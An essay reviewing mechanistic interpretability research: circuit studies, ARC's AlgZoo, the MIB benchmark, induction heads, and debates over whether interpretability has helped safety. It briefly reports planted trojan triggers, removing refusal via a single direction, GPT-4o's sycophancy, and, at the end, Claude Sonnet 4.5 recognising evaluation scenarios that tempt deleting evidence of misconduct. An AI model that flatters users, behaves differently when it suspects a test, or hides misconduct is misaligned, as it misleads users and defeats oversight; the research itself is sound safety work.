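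The team found a clear broad outline of how the model recalls an athlete's sport. The first two layers combine the parts of the name. The MLP layers that follow turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete that includes the sport, and later attention heads extract the sport. When the team replaced this last stage with a simple formula taken from the model's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. After simplifying the earlier stages too, the team had reduced the model's recall of athletes with two-token names to five MLP layers that got the sport right 86% of the time. It then tried to explain how the neurons in those layers look up the sport but "mostly failed", according to Google DeepMind's write-up.

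They tested two ideas. The simpler one was that individual neurons recognise full names directly. A neuron could do this by computing

max(0, *first name is Michael* + *surname is Jordan* − 1)

where each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. If that were all, the five layers would have no need of each other's results, and the same neurons would matter for everything the model knows about Jordan. Neither prediction held. Blocking the connections between the layers made the model noticeably worse. Across nine facts about Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.

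The team also measured how much each neuron responds to a combination of names beyond what it gives to each name separately:

*excess* = *a*(Michael Jordan) − *a*(Michael, other surname) − *a*(other first name, Jordan) + *a*(neither name)

Here *a* is the neuron's average activation. A neuron that adds up evidence from the two names has an excess of 0, and one that detects only the combination has a positive excess. For the typical athlete, only about 23% of the total effect came from neurons that detected the combination themselves and passed the result directly to the head that reads off the sport, so earlier layers must have done much of the combining.

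The other idea was that the early layers scramble names, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike, and the later layers look up the sport from the scrambled version. If so, nobody should be able to read the sport from the early layers, and it should appear suddenly once the lookup starts. Instead, it became gradually easier to read from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump late on. The early layers did partly break up the resemblance between people who share a name. The team thought the idea contained some truth but could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

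It did find one neuron that was much more active for baseball players than for others. Switching the neuron off made the model worse at identifying baseball players, but the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the heading "External links" on Wikipedia. A paper about that neuron alone might have looked like another neat case study.

After six or seven person-months the researchers essentially gave up. They came to think the task itself was the difficulty. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport barely helps predict George Brett's, so a model has to memorise each fact separately, and nothing in training pushes it to store them tidily. If the three sports are equally common and names don't help predict them, the sports of 1,500 athletes contain about 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,400 bits of information, and no explanation of the whole table could be shorter than that. A long explanation might still be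 readable, for instance if the model used one neuron per athlete, but that would waste neurons.

The team trained toy models to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and found them no easier to interpret, even with all the data they could want. According to a reader who corresponded with the researchers, they left these experiments out of the posts because the results were uniformly negative. So a toy model can be hard to interpret if its task has no pattern, and a count of published toy studies will miss some of the failures.

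The researchers took their failure as real evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model. They were less worried about whether mechanistic interpretability could be useful, and advised others to treat the lookup as a black box and study how later layers use its output. They expected most of the reasoning that matters for safety to happen in those later layers. This is a reasonable bet, but it could fail. They can read the sport from the lookup's output because they knew to look for sports, and someone searching for an unknown fact would not have that advantage.

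### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that it was struggling to explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and ARC trained them on simple tasks with known answers. The family ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

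These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and keep a running memory:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, *W* *h*ₜ + *u* *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the next number, *h*ₜ is the memory, and *W* and *u* are weights learned in training. After the network reads the last number, another set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position. A network with *d* memory units and *n* input numbers has *d*² + *d* + *nd* parameters.

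| Memory units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | almost 100% | full explanation |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full explanation |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial explanation |

ARC defines an explanation unusually strictly. An explanation must estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples and counting the mistakes. One standard is that the estimate should be at least as precise as counting mistakes would be for the same amount of computing. This is demanding, because counting mistakes on 10,000 random lists would estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

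The smallest network easily meets this standard. Its input has only two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The network's choice depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where the values of *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four regions, the network always chooses correctly. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹. This mismatch implies one error in about 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate.

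ARC also counts the coincidences an explanation has to assume. Each fact about the weights that could equally well have been otherwise counts as one bit. The total for this network is about 40 bits, and ARC calls an explanation full if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training had to do. This rules out explanations that only list what the network does in each region, because they are short when the input is two numbers but grow exponentially as the input gets longer.

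ARC explained five of the 16 memory units in the 432-parameter network. These five track the largest number so far, or the largest when one position is left out. In the list 3, 9, 5, the largest number without the 9 is 5, which is the second-largest in the full list. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 memory units that was right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have many connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the handmade network. ARC also had no way to track the small errors in its approximations.

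One reader soon found a simple formula for four of the units, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that switching off almost any unit badly hurt accuracy. The harder job was to derive such patterns from the weights, rather than by watching the network run, and to use them to estimate accuracy.

AlgZoo complicates Casper's argument that toy tasks are too easy because a person can write the program. A program to find the second-largest number is easy to write, and ARC even built a network that does it, but neither was enough to explain the network that training produced. This makes the existing successes on toy tasks look more impressive. It is discouraging only for those who want a complete account of a large model, since language models can do all the AlgZoo tasks too. Hardly any circuit study has explained anything by ARC's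 standard, but a partial explanation might still be enough to catch a particular flaw.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks side by side

Unlike these projects, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared familiar and unfamiliar tasks using the same methods and models. Two of its four tasks, indirect object identification and arithmetic, were already widely studied in the field. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because interpretability researchers had not studied them, and they were concerned that methods might improve on a narrow set of tasks without improving in general. One is a set of simple multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a box is when the prompt has just described it as brown. The other, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of school science questions, which developers had used to test leading language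 models.

The first half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. A method proposes circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the connections, the score is

∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

A perfect method would score 0, and circuits chosen at random score about 0.7. The table shows the best score that any method achieved.

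| Model | Indirect objects (familiar) | Arithmetic (familiar) | Simple multiple choice (new) | Easier science questions (new) | Harder science questions (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.01 | – | 0.04 | – | – |

In Llama, the largest of the three models, the methods did clearly worse on the new tasks, as the streetlight critique predicts. Task difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because Llama answered 92% of the simple multiple-choice questions (a new task) correctly but only 69% of the indirect-object ones (an old task). In Gemma, however, there was almost no gap. Even the methods' worst score on Llama was far better than chance, so they had not simply been fitted to the old tasks.

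Results differ in the second half, which tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result. In 17 + 25, for example, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a person would carry a 1. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, they can replace it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. On addition, the best method on Llama got the expected answer 52% of the time on average across layers, and 66% in the best layer. For the simple multiple-choice questions, where the intermediate result is the position of the right option in the list, the best method averaged 78% and reached 93% in the best layer. For the easier science questions, it averaged 74%.

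On this test, results were worse for the familiar task. One likely reason is that Mueller and colleagues had to guess the intermediate result beforehand, and Llama may not add by carrying digits as schoolchildren do. Years of attention to arithmetic hadn't made it obvious which intermediate result to look for. The comparison is rough because the intermediate results differ from task to task. Two familiar tasks and two new ones are also too few to separate the effect of familiarity from the tasks' other differences.

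This benchmark also requires less than the other projects in this section did, because a circuit can get a good score, close to 0, without anyone knowing what its parts do. "Fact Finding" got about this far with athletes, locating the lookup in five layers before it ran into trouble.

### Who chose the problem, and who knew the answer?

| Case | Who chose the problem | Was there a known answer? | How far the explanation got |
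|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's image classifier | A critic | Yes, hidden from the solvers | Nearly complete |
| Casper's transformer | A critic | The rule, but not the mechanism | Good predictions, but two competing accounts |
| Trojan benchmark | Benchmark designers | Yes, hidden from the people tested | Found some triggers, explained no mechanism |
| "Fact Finding" | The researchers, expecting difficulty | The facts, but not the mechanism | Clear outline, neurons unexplained |
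| AlgZoo, 432 parameters | The researchers, who invited others to try | The task, but not the mechanism | 5 of 16 units |
| MIB, new tasks | Benchmark designers | The right answers, but not the mechanism | Located important parts |

Researchers did not do worst on problems that someone else picked, as they should have if their freedom to choose were the main reason for their successes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took days to solve a stranger's puzzle about an image classifier, while Google DeepMind's team got stuck on a problem it chose itself, how a language model looks up facts about athletes. The cases differ more in whether the network had learned something with a short description. The image classifier had, and the athlete lookup apparently had not. Researchers can't always tell beforehand which kind of network they have. A one-line program can do ARC's task, but the network trained on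 it was still hard to explain.

Researchers could grade an explanation against a known mechanism, but only the image classifier came close to having one. A rule that generates the training labels is a weaker check, as the dispute over the transformer shows. Planting a flaw gives a more certain answer to a narrower question, since the organisers knew that the trigger was a carrot. Later auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden goal and another has to find it, work the same way.

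The problems in the table are not a random sample either. Casper wanted a rule that was not too simple, the trojan designers needed triggers that people could name, and Google DeepMind's team looked for a behaviour spread over many neurons. Averaging the results would show how well the field does on problems that its members considered a fair or difficult test in those years. Researchers might be able to explain a higher or lower share of a language model's ordinary behaviours.

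## Have findings from easy cases held in larger models and on other tasks?

Defenders of easy case studies expect them to produce knowledge that researchers can reuse. A larger model might contain the same mechanism as a small one, the methods that found the mechanism might still work there, and the analysis might still take a manageable amount of labour. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a method could work perfectly in a large model and show that the small model's mechanism is missing.

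### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best candidate for a mechanism that recurs. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later comes to "Ada" again. The model should expect "Quill", and two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict it:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at the position of "Quill" looks back one token and records that "Ada" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" looks for a position with that record, finds "Quill", and raises its score as the next token.

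*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "Quill" and the second "Ada" share no information until after the first step.

Anthropic researchers first described induction heads in tiny models. Others have since looked for them in other models by feeding each model the same string of random tokens twice. At each repeated token, an induction head should attend to the token that followed it the first time. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that the best head gave that token 87% to 98% of its attention, compared with about 1% for a random head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models of the same size with a built-in copying component developed only four, which suggests that the heads' role is to copy.

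Induction heads also matter to what these models do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three language models as they predicted patterns in artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

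In 2022 Anthropic researchers suggested that induction heads might be the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used a more familiar test, in which 12 models were shown ten worked examples of a task, such as translating a word, and asked for the next answer.

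Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. Adding that output to a run without any examples often lets the model do the task anyway. The two kinds of head barely overlap but behave somewhat alike, so Yin and Steinhardt switched off each kind while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind on. In models with more than a billion parameters, losing induction heads hurt performance about as little as losing random heads, while losing function vector heads hurt it a lot. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally. Someone who had studied only that model would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in larger ones.

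Induction heads could still matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, and speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the function vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of the training text. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% lower than an ordinary model's.

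Both models were then tested on 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries with theirs. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, so that copying could not help, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The main comparison used one training run for each model, both models were weak at these tasks, and some induction heads remained. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that this kind of in-context learning depends on a burst of copying ability early in training.

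The mechanism found in the tiny models has held up very well, much better than the early account of its importance. Researchers could find this difference only by testing larger models and ordinary tasks.

### Addition on a clock

Later work on the small network that adds numbers as angles on a 113-hour clock has given a more complicated picture. The network scores each answer by adding up several cosines, all of which equal 1 for the right answer. With only one cosine, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, and a small error could make the network choose it. Using several cosines is like checking clocks that run at different speeds, because a wrong answer that nearly matches on one will usually be far off on another.

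Even toy models do not always learn this procedure. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could make it learn a different procedure for the same task. They called the two procedures the clock and the pizza.

Ordinary language models learn from text to add without taking a remainder. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers along a helix. Angles in the helix's circular part encode where a number falls in cycles of lengths such as 10 and 100, and its straight part encodes the number's size. They argued that the models add by combining these angles, much as the small network does. But Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who studied some of the same models in 2024, had described them as using a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many neurons each respond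 to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and together make the right answer likely.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model adds 36 and 59 using one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out that it ends in 5. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1.

These accounts may describe the same computation at different levels, since a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 tracks a position on a ten-hour clock. The toy network gave researchers something useful to look for, because periodic representations of numbers were not an obvious guess. Researchers have not found a language model that uses its complete algorithm, in which one formula explains nearly everything.

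### One circuit, other tasks and prompts

A model that used a separate circuit for every task would be about as hard to understand through its circuits as through its weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for shared circuit components between the indirect-object (IOI) task, which requires picking the right name, and a task that seems unrelated. The second task's prompt lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small is bad at this, so they used GPT-2 Medium, about three times as large, after confirming that its IOI circuit is much like the small model's.

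The model uses 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) in both tasks. In each task, it detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. The repeated word is the name to avoid in the name task and the object whose colour the model should give in the colour task.

GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time on the colour task. The heads that suppress the wrong name in the IOI task were also active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues made four heads act as they would in the IOI circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Using one circuit to repair another task is better evidence of reuse than a count of shared heads. However, the team picked the colour task because they expected it to work like the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, the greater-than circuit has essentially nothing in common with the IOI circuit.

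Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the IOI task but repeated Mary's name in an extra sentence or two. This repetition makes the three-step procedure fail, and it had already caused errors in the original study. They compared the preference for the right name in the whole of GPT-2 small with that in the published circuit alone.

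| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model did worse on the new prompts, but the circuit did almost as well as before. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition get their input only from the second "John", and the test ablates every other path. The new prompts are difficult because Mary has also appeared before, but the test removes that information from the heads' input, so their output always counts against John.

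When the team searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, it found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common. But the published account of how those heads solve the task did not hold on the new prompts.

Smaller changes can matter too. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared three circuits with their full models on a million pairs of prompts each to find the worst cases. The IOI circuit's worst failures often occurred when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The docstring circuit also had serious failures. The greater-than circuit did better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. The test was harsh because it combined prompts more freely than the original studies did, but each prompt was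 an ordinary example of its task.

One reason for such failures may be that the IOI circuit is an average over several circuits. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits formed clusters. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on details of wording in a small Pythia model. The same heads often received different signals in different clusters. When the team translated the task into other languages, the model reused many of the same components but often passed language-specific signals between them. A label such as "name mover" can therefore stay correct even when the signals that determine which name the head picks change.

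### Later in training and at other sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence that circuits persist. They extracted circuits for four tasks (IOI, greater-than, choosing a pronoun, and making a verb agree with its subject) from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training.

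Individual heads did not reliably keep their roles during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over. The overall procedure for IOI was much more stable. For each step, the team calculated how much of the possible effect came from the heads that were supposed to perform it. From the time the circuit formed until training ended at 300 billion tokens, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final copying step. Results were similar in the larger models.

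Some details differed between models. The larger models used heads that detect duplicate names, but the 160-million-parameter model did not. One type of head that works against the right answer in GPT-2 small helps in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues warn that they chose tasks simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. All their models came from one family and were trained on the same data, which makes agreement more likely.

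Comparing two circuits can also mislead, because two searches of the same model may produce different diagrams. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this with a copying task that induction heads can do. After a string like A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. The team built strings from four groups of words, ranging from rarer to more common, and from a mixture of all four. For each of these five sets, it ran an automated search three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

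In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two searches on the same group of words shared only 38.5% of their combined connections, and searches on different groups shared 36.6%. The low overlap between groups is therefore weak evidence that the model has special mechanisms for rare words. Circuits for rarer words were slightly larger in most of the models.

The functional tests instead suggested that the circuits shared one mechanism. Circuits from repeated searches did almost equally well on each other's test data. Connections that the search had selected for only one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups at least 81% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference,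 Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models.

Two very different diagrams may describe the same computation, so a mechanism may recur even when the diagrams differ. But this also makes recurrence harder to establish. Comparisons that list only the heads can exaggerate how complete a circuit is. When researchers kept all the outgoing connections of the selected components, rather than only those the search had chosen, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Merullo and colleagues' 78% is a count of heads, so it may also overstate how much the two tasks have in common.

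### Do the methods work on a model with 70 billion parameters?

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried the standard methods on Chinchilla, a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, focusing more on how it finds the letter, A to D, that goes with the answer than on how it knows the answer. Only the large model can do this well. It scored 68% on a broad set of exam questions, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about as well as guessing.

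Three techniques carried over without much trouble. Since each component adds its output to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate its direct contribution to the scores of the four letters from a single run:

contribution = *W* *f* / *r*

Here *f* is the component's output, *W* converts the stream into scores, and *r* is the model's final rescaling. Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Activation patching confirmed that these were enough to recover most of the model's performance, and attention plots showed where the heads attended. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attended to the letter of the right answer and copied it.

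Narrowing the search from the model's 5,120 attention heads to 32 was a success for the methods, but the team also wanted to know how a correct letter head identifies its target. The parts of the head's activity that distinguish the four letters fit in only three dimensions, and the team guessed that these represent a position in a list, such as "second item". It tested the guess by changing the prompts.

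Removing the introduction or changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The heads therefore use some general information and some that is specific to the letters A to D. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed not to contribute.

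This test was favourable in some ways. Lieberum and colleagues picked another algorithmic task, and used six exam subjects in which Chinchilla did especially well because they assumed the circuit would be easier to find there. They mainly examined the last stage of the computation and left out how the model retrieves the facts. They also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much less influence overall. The study shows that researchers can find important components in a model of this size, but it gives much less reason to think they can say exactly what those components represent.

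Franco and colleagues' results show a similar gap. Their method found circuits of about 85 components for the IOI task in both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B, a model nearly 20 times as large. But an automated test found a short description that fitted for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and only 31% in Gemma. The two models differ in more than size, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

### Does the labour stay affordable?

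Larger models take more work and compute to study. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits tend to have more components in larger models, and they skipped circuit extraction for the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters because it required too much compute. The 75 circuits in "Many Circuits, One Mechanism" took about 736 hours of GPU time, or around 10 hours each, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers should also repeat every search, which takes more compute, given the finding that a single search can't separate stable connections from accidental ones. Newer techniques reduce the compute needed. Franco and colleagues' method, for example, needs only one run of the model per prompt.

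Human time has been the tighter limit, since someone has to work out what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken. They told the agent which components belonged to each of six published circuits, including one with 64 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent proposed explanations, ran experiments and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component.

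The agent's explanations often matched those of the human researchers, though not consistently. A simpler system that read a fixed set of results and answered at once did about as well, so the agent's freedom to design experiments had not clearly helped. Claude also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits. Sometimes the evidence favoured the agent's explanation over the researchers'. Human researchers had labelled one head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

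Automation will probably make the labour manageable well before anyone can be sure that the explanations are right. On the engineering side of the streetlight critique, a critic in 2023 could reasonably say that manual circuit analysis would never keep up with the largest models. The more pressing difficulty now is checking thousands of plausible explanations when no human has worked out the answers.

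### Which circuits get a second look?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, which urges researchers to study how models develop during training, that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single moment. They write that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, "we typically do not know" whether GPT-2 Medium or a version trained from a different random starting point also has it. They don't count the studies with this limitation, and the IOI circuit is an exception because Merullo and colleagues checked for it in GPT-2 Medium. Their general point is still hard to dispute. Follow-up studies keep using the same few tasks, mostly IOI, greater-than and copying.

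Biderman and colleagues also argue against making claims about one particular neuron, since training can move the same function elsewhere. The follow-up studies support this. Findings have held up best across models and tasks when they describe a general operation, such as copying what followed the same token earlier in the text, or suppressing a repeated name. Claims about which head performs the operation, which connections it needs, or exactly what signal it responds to have often failed when the prompt or model changed. Judgements of how much a mechanism matters have also held up poorly, as induction heads show.

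Even the successes may come from a favourable sample. Researchers first chose tasks they expected to explain in a small model, then mostly rechecked the ones that had produced a clear and well-known mechanism. Tigges and colleagues wanted tasks that small models could do and that others had already studied. Merullo and colleagues looked for reuse where they expected to find it. These choices were sensible, but they leave open how often a randomly chosen published circuit from GPT-2 small would reappear.

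Researchers may also be more likely to find a mechanism in a larger model because they already know what to look for. A team that expects name movers will test for them, and could miss a different procedure running alongside them. A fairer check would be to pick published circuits at random and have someone who has never seen the original explanations analyse the same tasks in a larger model. An AI agent could do this cheaply, but only for circuits whose explanations were not in its training data.

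## Has this research helped with problems that matter for safety?

A mechanism can recur in every large model and still be of no use to anyone. In 2023 Casper proposed judging interpretability tools as an engineer would, by what people can do with them. On this standard, a tool counts if it helps people do at least one of three things:

- predict how a system will behave on new inputs
- control the system, for example by showing which parameters to change
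- replace the system with a simpler equivalent, worked out from its insides

The tool also has to do this better than other methods, including those that don't use the model's internals. The study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small met only part of this standard. Its circuit helped the researchers predict some of the model's mistakes, but someone could have found those mistakes without the circuit.

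Comparing interpretability tools with other methods matters because even the best of these tools may not be worth using. If Borowski and colleagues had compared only different kinds of synthetic image, readers would not have learned that ordinary photographs worked better. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar mistake. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 ranking sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team learned little in the first six months about what the technique was good for.

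A tool that performs worse than other methods overall can still be worth having if it finds flaws they miss. Suppose, hypothetically, that behavioural tests find 60% of a model's dangerous flaws and an interpretability tool finds 30%. If the tool also finds 30% of the flaws that the tests miss, the two together find 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 72%. Casper's standard allows for this because it also counts tools that do something useful that no other method can.

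### Casper's predictions

In May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published a study of sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper gave probabilities for ten things the study might do. Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024) reports that the study did three of them, including having people judge whether features seemed coherent, which Casper had thought 99% likely. The seven it did not do included finding and removing a harmful behaviour more effectively than existing methods.

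Casper scored each prediction 1 − *p* if it came true and −*p* if it did not, where *p* was its probability. The total is the number of predictions that came true minus the number Casper had expected:

score = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the study had underperformed, but the shortfall is small. The two most likely items accounted for 1.94 of the 3.74 expected, and the third had a probability above 50%, so Casper expected at most 1.3 of the remaining seven to happen. If those seven were independent and about equally likely, there was at least a 24% chance that none would happen. The forecast was good, and it mainly shows that Casper already had low expectations.

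Casper's objection to the evidence applies whatever the score. A commenter asked whether the study's steering examples, in which researchers changed the model's behaviour by turning features up or down, counted as a practical task. Casper replied that these were still under the streetlight, and that a better experiment would start from a list of edits fixed in advance and compare the results with fine-tuning and other ways of changing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, because a sparse autoencoder needs a lot of computing power before anyone can make the first edit.

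Casper had also begun to wonder whether Anthropic was "safety washing", or using safety to promote work of little practical value. A policy memo from the investment firm a16z had claimed that recent advances had solved the black-box problem in AI. A commenter blamed the firm for the error, since Anthropic's researchers had openly discussed what remained to be done. Casper called this basically fair, but thought that sweeping claims about interpretable features had contributed to the misunderstanding.

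In a follow-up prediction market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, traders bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, in a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The market showed a 16% chance at one point and resolved to "no" in June 2025. Eight was a high bar, however, and we can't tell from the result how many of the ten accomplishments researchers had achieved.

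Later in 2024 Casper was more hopeful, and sorted interpretability research into five tiers:

1. asserting an interpretation
2. using it to make a simple prediction that turns out to be right
3. doing a useful kind of task in a toy or hand-picked setting
4. doing a useful task better than other methods can, or one that they can't do at all
5. reducing the risks from AI on balance

Casper put most of the best recent work in the third tier. One example was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic altered to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. Another was a study that removed a known gender bias from a small model. Casper preferred the gender bias study because its method could work even when researchers didn't know exactly what they were looking for.

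In Casper's view, research had "barely" reached the fourth tier, through a 2023 study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. Nothing had reached the fifth. Casper thought that unless something did, the whole field would have been a waste from a safety standpoint. Useful tools might not be enough, since developers could use them to make AI more capable. Attackers with access to a model's weights could also use the finding that a single direction largely controls refusal to stop the model refusing.

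Casper then made eight new predictions about the next paper on sparse autoencoders from a leading company, each of which required the technique to beat other methods. His probabilities added up to 1.65, so he expected between one and two of the predictions to come true. A Google DeepMind researcher objected that a good result on any one of them would probably get its own paper, so the score would depend heavily on how a team divided its work into papers. Casper also thought forecasters were too pessimistic in giving sparse autoencoders a 63% chance of beating other methods on a practical task within a year. Google DeepMind's team later cut back its work on the technique after disappointing results on such tasks.

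### Better models, but safer ones?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts answers the charge that interpretability has not improved AI systems by giving several examples where it has. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network relied on, and used it to build a record-setting image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Other findings improved image transformers and methods for steering language models.

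Induction heads are a good reply to the engineering version of the streetlight critique. State-space models compress earlier text into a limited memory, which makes it hard for them to copy a phrase from far back. Research on induction heads showed how much language models rely on copying, and designers of newer state-space models tried to add that ability. Researchers had first explained these heads in tiny models, so an easy case study helped people design new models.

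But these are mostly examples of models becoming more accurate or more efficient, which doesn't make them safer. Steering is the most likely exception, since people can use it to reduce harmful behaviour. Potts also defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal studies of how transformers keep track of word order. Few critics would deny that such analysis is useful, and little of it resembles a circuit study. Potts had already made a similar argument to Casper about a fine-tuning method that edits a model's activations. Casper thought interpretability had inspired the method, but that the method didn't depend on any specific mechanism researchers had found.

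Potts treats safety as the critics' strongest point and concedes, "I still don't have a success story to point to here." In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users and agreeing with almost anything they said. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no one used a circuit to find or fix the problem.

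Potts would rely on behavioural testing to assess a model's risks today, while investing in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The following month, Anthropic described an early case of such a failure.

### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic published the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report, with the model in September 2025. As far as the company knew, the report described the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals.

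One behavioural test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% of its answers it said that the situation looked like a test.

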